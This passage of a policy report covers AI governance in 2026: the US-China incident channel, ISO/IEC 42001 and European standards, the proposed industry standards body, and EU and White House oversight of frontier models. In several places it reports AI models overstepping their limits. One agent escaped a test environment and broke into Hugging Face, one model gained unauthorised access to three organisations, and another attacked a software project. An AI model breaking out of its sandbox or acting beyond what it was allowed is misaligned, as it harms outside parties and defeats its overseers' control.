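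The channel was still being planned in the autumn. A week after the announcement, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, wrote that Washington had yet to propose the system. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, again spoke of plans for a rapid warning channel. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) added that the channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and that the governments also planned to share good testing practices. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for warnings.

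Neither government has publicly given companies a role, but the channel could hardly work without them. Suppose an AI agent running on an American developer's computers broke into the network of a Chinese hospital. The developer would probably notice before any US official did. If patients were in imminent danger and the incident met the definition in SB 53, the company would have 24 hours to alert an authority, which could be the local police. If the agent had only copied files, the company might have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Without a report from the company, the US government would have nothing to pass on to Beijing, even if the two governments had a good channel.

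A company might also hesitate to give its home government a full account, because a warning meant for Washington could reach Beijing and reveal a weakness in the company's model. The two governments could reduce that concern by agreeing on a short first message that describes the danger and how to stop it, but not how the model works. Each government would also need to name an office that its companies could call at any hour.

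## Writing common technical standards

Technical standards give companies and governments shared definitions and shared ways to test AI systems and manage their risks. Without a shared definition of "incident", for example, one country's warning about an AI incident is of little use to another. ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, JTC 1/SC 42. The European Union relies on its own committee, JTC 21, for standards that support the AI Act. Three American developers now plan a third body, which would be independent of both committees.

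### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. Its members are countries, each represented by one national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) or the British Standards Institution (BSI). Roughly 40 countries participate fully and must vote, while others observe. Each participating country has one vote, whether or not any of its companies builds frontier models.

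| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or an organisation with a formal link to the committee, suggests a new standard | Two-thirds of the votes cast, and at least five countries that offer experts |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, and the working group answers them | Consensus, as judged by the committee's leaders |
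| Draft International Standard | National bodies vote and comment over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again over eight weeks; the committee can skip this stage if the text needs no technical changes | The same majorities |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years | |

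The whole process often takes about three years.

Company employees take part through their national standards bodies. In the United States, the INCITS/AI committee prepares the American position. Companies pay to join it, and each member organisation has a vote on that position. A company with offices in several countries can usually join several national committees, so it may help shape more than one country's vote.

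National bodies also nominate the experts in the working groups. These experts officially act in a personal capacity, though an employer normally pays their salary and travel. The editor of a draft has particular influence because they write the text and suggest how to settle each comment. By the time countries vote, the experts may have argued over the wording for two years, and a country that wants a large change has to persuade many others to reject the draft. A company can therefore influence a standard more by supplying a good expert early than by lobbying its national body before the final vote.

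Editors do not have to work for companies. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an announcement for a talk in May, describes an editor at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. At SC 42, Gealy edits a document on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models, and a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary work item comes before the formal proposal, so in May 2026 a general SC 42 standard on the safety of models was still far from complete.

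### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its work. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it, from a frontier developer to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool.

The organisation decides which of its activities the system will cover and writes an AI policy. Senior managers have to assign responsibilities and provide enough money and staff. The organisation then assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them, and considers how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and information for users. The organisation has to state which controls it applies and explain why it leaves out any others. It must also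 carry out internal audits, have managers review the results and correct any problems.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, if a model might help criminals write malware, its developer records that risk and rates it by its own criteria. The developer might decide to filter dangerous requests, name someone to run the filter and keep evidence that it works. If the filter fails, the developer has to find the cause and fix it.

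A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has approved, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and check records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Early auditors worked under general rules for management systems. *ISO/IEC 42006*, which the *AI Governance Handbook* lists among the standards of 2025, added requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management.

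A certificate is decent evidence that a company has a working process for AI risks. Customers abroad who cannot inspect the company know that an outsider has looked at its records, an assurance they don't get from an unchecked report to the OECD. But the auditors don't try to break the developer's malware filter, and the standard doesn't set a test score that models must reach, so two certified companies can tolerate very different levels of the same risk. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or offices, so a buyer needs to read its scope.

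Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. In the July 2026 test, its Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. This does not show that Anthropic broke the standard, because a developer whose model attacks other people's software can remain certified if it investigates and corrects the problem through the process it has set up.

There is still a good argument for certifying processes. A certificate for a particular model soon goes out of date because models change between tests, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the processes, but an auditor who visits once a year can't monitor a model continuously.

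Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific about severe risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and differ. A standard that combined a framework's capability thresholds with the audit routine of ISO/IEC 42001 would give auditors much firmer criteria, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

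### JTC 21 and the presumption of conformity

European standards can have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, set up JTC 21 in 2021 to write AI standards for Europe. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. The request covers areas including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, mainly for high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring or medical devices.

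When a standard is finished, the Commission assesses it and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can challenge the presumption if it has evidence that a product is unsafe. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the law. Most companies will probably follow the standards, because doing so is cheaper than arguing with a regulator about an untested alternative.

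JTC 21 can adopt texts from SC 42, which saves work and helps companies that sell worldwide. But ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit for the AI Act because it starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC released it for public comment on 30 October 2025, making it the first of the requested standards to reach that stage.

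By then the committee was badly behind schedule, as the Commission had originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. They handed the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a successful first vote. In November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

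In May 2026, Z/Yen still described Gealy as co-editor of JTC 21's risk management standard. Even if the committee meets its target, the Commission must assess each standard and publish its reference before the presumption of conformity applies. Companies are therefore unlikely to have a full set of harmonised standards before 2027.

The delay matters less for frontier models, because the 2023 request was mostly about high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models can use the EU code of practice in the meantime. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If the Commission later requests one, the people who sit on JTC 21 will have a large say in what replaces the code.

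### Who sits in the committees

ISO publishes the names of the countries that take part in SC 42, but not a full list of the working-group experts and their employers. The best-known count of members by employer covers the European committee, JTC 21. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Microsoft and IBM each had several people on the committee. A much smaller share of members came from civil society groups.

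The group sees this as a problem for democracy as well as a problem of balance. The AI Act's requirements are broad, and the standards determine much of what they mean in practice. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, for example, leaves open how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough. If most of the experts who answer those questions work for companies, then companies help write the details of the law they have to follow.

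JTC 21's defenders can point out that countries cast the formal votes. The Commission also sent its request to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, the third European standards body, where companies vote directly. Consumer groups and trade unions can send experts too. The interests of the 55% also differ. A hospital supplier that buys AI wants detailed documentation from the developer, who may prefer to provide less, and a consultant who sells compliance advice may favour stricter rules than either.

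These points apply better to the votes than to the drafting. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, while a small charity may have to give up its other work to do the same. Charities can comment on the finished draft, but by then the basic choices are hard to reverse. A head count probably understates large developers' advantage, because someone who rarely attends counts the same as someone who attends every meeting.

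The strongest reason to accept many company experts on standards committees is their knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at US agencies, write that the expertise to test frontier capabilities has increasingly moved into the private sector. A committee without those people might prescribe a test that models pass easily, or one that nobody can run. But outsiders can acquire much of this knowledge. Gealy came to AI standards after fifteen years as an electrical engineer in spacecraft testing. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government AI institutes take a central role across several standards processes, partly because of their in-house technical expertise. The UK institute's later work on cyber ranges makes that proposal look more realistic than it did in 2024.

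Standards also involve decisions that technical knowledge can't settle. An engineer who has red-teamed a model knows how many attempts a fair test needs, but has no special authority to decide how large a chance of a successful attack the public should accept. Companies therefore have a good claim to help write the test but a much weaker one to set the passing mark, which affects people outside the committee as well as the companies' own sales. JTC 21 would be more credible if it separated the two decisions and left the passing mark to public authorities.

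### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Frontier developers also complain that formal standards take too long. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a Standards Body, which would revise its tests about every three months. The body would be under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

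The body would use benchmark results to decide which models count as frontier-class. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the assessments had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States, whatever its country of origin. Hassabis wanted the body to develop tests that developers had not seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

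His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers. FINRA's members fund it but do not fully control it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. FINRA's public governors must outnumber the industry's representatives, though Nguyen and colleagues note a persistent concern that public members can drift towards other priorities.

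The federal part of the plan soon met opposition. Hassabis had told Axios that he hoped the body would be at work "before year-end" (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Three days after his essay, according to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

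The three companies continued without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

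The most detailed account of SAFA's planned work is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out voluntary commitments they have already made, which could be quite valuable because the Seoul commitments left so much for each company to decide.

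| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who takes part | Membership generally compulsory for brokers who deal with the public | Frontier developers, by choice at first | Founded by three companies; membership rules undecided |
| Testing | Examines its members' conduct | Tests models with federal agencies | Supports outside tests; may or may not run its own |
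| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and bans | Could keep a model off the US market once review becomes compulsory | Not settled |

If the reports are right, SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's industry funding and self-regulation, but without the legally required membership and government oversight that give FINRA its force. No agency would check whether SAFA's rules were strict enough, and a founder that disliked a finding could presumably leave. SAFA might still change behaviour if large customers or insurers insisted on its standards, or if a court treated them as evidence of reasonable care. That pressure would depend on SAFA's reputation, which would suffer if it approved a model that then caused serious harm.

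The working group also had not decided how to divide testing between SAFA and CAISI. Some members thought CAISI might lack the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to run tests too. A shortage of public money is a real problem, but it could equally be a reason to give CAISI a larger budget, since CAISI does not depend on the companies it tests.

People under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-known outsiders would help SAFA's credibility, and much more so if the founders could not dismiss them or cut their budget after an unwelcome report.

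Critics object to the plan for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. 李 reports a fear that the new standards would keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. Meta and many such developers are not expected to face the first assessments, but SAFA's rules could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They might then have to meet standards written by three rivals, which could raise competition law questions.

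The companies do not appear to have announced a launch as of early December 2026, but their reported timetable gives them until early 2027. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, which suggests that at least one founder does not think self-regulation is enough.

### A US industry body and international standards

Hassabis presented his proposal as a starting point for shared international standards. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) noted reports that he had discussed it with European officials, the White House and competing developers. But SAFA would have no formal place in the international system. It could not vote in SC 42 because it would not be a national standards body, and following its rules would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

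SAFA's texts could still become international standards. Its members could take a draft to INCITS/AI and ask the United States to propose it. ISO and IEC's joint committee also has a faster route, which lets approved organisations submit a finished specification directly for a vote by national bodies. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021, after an industry group developed it. On this route, countries would judge a text that companies had already written and probably put into use. That would save years but leave other governments with little choice beyond approval, rejection and small corrections.

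SAFA could have more influence without any vote. If its founders used one set of tests for every model they sold, customers in Kenya or Brazil would receive models tested to American industry standards, regardless of what SC 42 did. Governments without an AI institute might refer to those standards in their own rules.

Other governments may well resist having an American industry-funded body judge international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant. China, which votes in SC 42 and has its own standards bodies, has even less reason to accept this. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, already describes the many competing efforts as "a cacophony rather than solutions", and another body could make the problem worse.

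Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. They would also have only neutral funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and direct the companies' money to shared testing tools. Companies should provide model access together with the multi-year funding, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The reported plans for SAFA include none of these protections. The companies could add the most important one before the launch by sending SAFA's test methods to SC 42 for review and letting governments set the passing marks.

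## The European Union's code and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies behind SAFA, have also accepted two sets of rules for frontier models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they obey the AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the three companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not backed by a statute. Both cover models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or that act in ways their developers did not intend.

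### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on its model the information they need. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the documentation duties.

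Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, even if the models are open. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it (including through simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms the Commission has in mind, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and models that escape human control.

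A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission, unlike California's regulators, can therefore expect companies to identify themselves, though a company that doesn't might go undetected for a while.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models that were already on the market, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

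### How the rules reach companies abroad

An American or Chinese company that offers its model to customers in the EU has the same duties as a French one, a point 高 (2026) stressed for readers outside Europe in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Before selling in the EU, a provider from outside it must generally appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that keeps copies of the documentation and answers the authorities' questions, so the Commission has a contact in Europe even if the company has no office there.

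The Act covers roughly only those models placed on the EU market. A company that uses a model only internally, and not to provide a product or service to others, has generally not placed it on the market. The same is probably true of a model sold only outside the EU. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations, would therefore have been outside these rules when it came out, even though an attacker who stole it could have used it against European networks. When journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

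### What a signature changes

Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for recording the documentation the Act requires. The copyright chapter includes promises to give rights holders a way to complain and to respect websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect training data. These two chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

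*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the code is meant to help companies meet existing obligations and creates no new ones. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can check a signatory against the code, while a company that relies on its own method can expect more questions about it. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The AI Act also allows the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

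Signing the code protects a company less than following a harmonised European standard would, because the code does not create a formal presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code and then ignores it is not protected. Breaking the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but the company would have to show in some other way that it had obeyed the law, probably while the AI Office was already asking about its conduct.

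Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 companies that signed the whole code:

- Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

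xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta has not signed at all, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. The Commission does not explain why the list has become shorter, but Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have all stayed, so the change matters little for frontier models.

### The safety and security chapter, step by step

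The chapter contains ten commitments, which follow a model from its development to its use by customers.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework sets risk tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards each tier requires. In it, the company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to continue. The company has to finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send it to the AI Office within five business days. It then reviews the framework at least once a year.

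Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, so a company could reuse a good part of the document it wrote for them. The estimates are a useful addition because if a developer expects to reach a dangerous tier within nine months, the AI Office can start thinking about suitable tests before the model exists.

**Risk assessment.** The company must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks specific to the model. For each risk, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of additional computing power.

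Outside evaluators must take part as well, with two exceptions. A company can proceed without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can test frontier models, but it could become an easy excuse if companies offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

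The company then compares the estimated risk with its tiers, adds a safety margin for what it does not know, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back.

A developer might set its highest acceptable risk tier so that a model may explain the chemistry of nerve agents at textbook level but not correct a novice's failed synthesis. If tests show that the model sometimes corrects one, the developer can't release it on the grounds that it usually refuses. It needs safeguards that bring the risk back within the tier, with a safety margin. The developer chooses the tier itself, as it would under the Seoul text, but it must justify the choice to a regulator, which can reject the reasoning and use its powers under the Act if the remaining risk is too high.

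**Mitigation.** The chapter separates safety measures, which make the model less dangerous to use, from security measures, which protect it from theft. For safety, a developer might remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give a new capability to vetted customers first. For security, the company has to name the kinds of attackers it wants to withstand and protect the weights against them. These must include at least outside groups not backed by a state and the company's own employees. The company may also choose to defend against foreign intelligence services, but the minimum does not explicitly require that.

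**Model report.** Before releasing a model, the company writes a report that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and argues why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also state when that argument would no longer hold. The company normally sends the AI Office an unredacted report by the day the model reaches the market, but if it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days for the full one. It must update the report if it later has reason to think its argument has failed. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months.

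The model report is probably the most valuable document in the arrangement. In it, the company commits to a specific argument about one product, which a regulator can test, whereas an OECD report describes the company's general practices. However, the Act doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release, and if the report arrives on launch day, the Office has no time to object before customers start using the model.

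After release, the company watches for serious incidents and reports them by the code's deadline, which ranges from 2 to 15 days depending on the kind of harm.

The remaining commitments cover responsibility inside the company, protection for employees who raise concerns, and records, which the company must keep for at least ten years. A signatory also publishes summaries of its framework and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That condition leaves a lot to the company's judgement, so the public may learn far less than the AI Office does.

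### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office received its full powers over model providers. It can demand documents and information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

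The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have used the one-year grace period to check whether their models were covered, prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or meet the requirements of its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

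Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described those questions to Euractiv two days later (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It did not send these questions to every developer of advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

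More than 30 companies received a request about copyright. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The code had only 22 signatories, counting xAI, so at least nine of these companies had not signed it. The Commission evidently also scrutinizes companies that refuse the code.

The safety requests became more pointed after two incidents that summer. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly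 in connection with particular incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the two companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen publicly confirmed requests to providers of the most advanced models but did not name either company.

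In November the Commission followed up with both companies. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market.

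### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The two companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and according to Constantin, lawyers say this means it does not cover the testing incidents. The exemption is sensible because developers need to test dangerous capabilities, and punishing them for finding problems would encourage them to look less hard.

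But an exemption for laboratory work is hard to apply once the model has broken into somebody else's computers. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, though that phrase was written for planned trials, so a court might not apply it to an accident. The Commission has a better argument if a model in one of these incidents was already on sale in Europe, or went on sale later. The provider then has to assess the risk of losing control of that model, and an escape during testing is highly relevant evidence. On this reading, the Commission could demand the records of the test even if the test broke no European rule.

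The code does not settle whether the Act applies before a model is released. Its safety and security chapter covers a model's whole life, including development, but it claims to add nothing to the Act. If the Act does not apply before release, a signatory could argue that it cannot be fined at that stage for breaking the code's promises about development. The Commission would then have to wait for a release before it could act on a danger that was already present.

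### Staff, politics and the later deadlines

The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

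Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed, and the Commission has mostly asked questions. This start is defensible because the Act expects the AI Office to request information before it evaluates a model, and a fine based on little evidence might not survive in court. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU would need the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and 38 safety specialists can check only some of them.

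Pressure from Washington makes large fines riskier for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most of the frontier AI companies that the AI Office would have to fine for a failure are also American.

The EU kept the original date for its rules on general-purpose models when it delayed other parts of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The European Commission's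 *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, with the ban taking effect in December 2026.

### Four layers of control in the White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord after a meeting at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text is about one page long, plus a page of signatures, and Trump published it on his social network. It uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

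The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
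3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks use a similar arrangement. The people who take a risk control it first, a separate team checks them, auditors check that team, and the board hears from all of them. This helps when someone in a company knows about a problem but nobody with the authority to stop a launch hears of it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have asked about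 those concerns in time.

But the layers are only as strict as the standard they apply, and the accord doesn't set one. It contains no capability thresholds and no rule on when a company must stop. An auditor could find that every control works as designed while the company releases a model whose risk would be unacceptable under the European code. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice, a task that SAFA could take over if its founders launch it.

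Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also praised the companies' self-policing and said it was hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. "Morally binding" is a fairly accurate description of the legal position, since the companies have given their word and the government has announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who use AI for harm. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and might one day treat a broken public promise as deception.

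Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, another signatory, used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead wrote that, thanks to the president, the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text partly supports both views, since it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but does not commit anyone to proposing them.

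### The December and January deadlines

The accord had no dates, and it took two months to get some. The White House gave the job to a task force known as the Super Intelligence Force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December its members met the six companies, with SpaceX representing its AI business xAI, and the White House published a list of deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

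| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who will see the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
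| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the six companies will use the same minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company has kept to the accord | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The largest gap is that the audits have no completion date. A company keeps its promise if it signs a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor delivers nothing until after the company's next two models are on sale. Frontier developers now release new models every few months, so an audit without a deadline could easily describe a model that customers no longer use.

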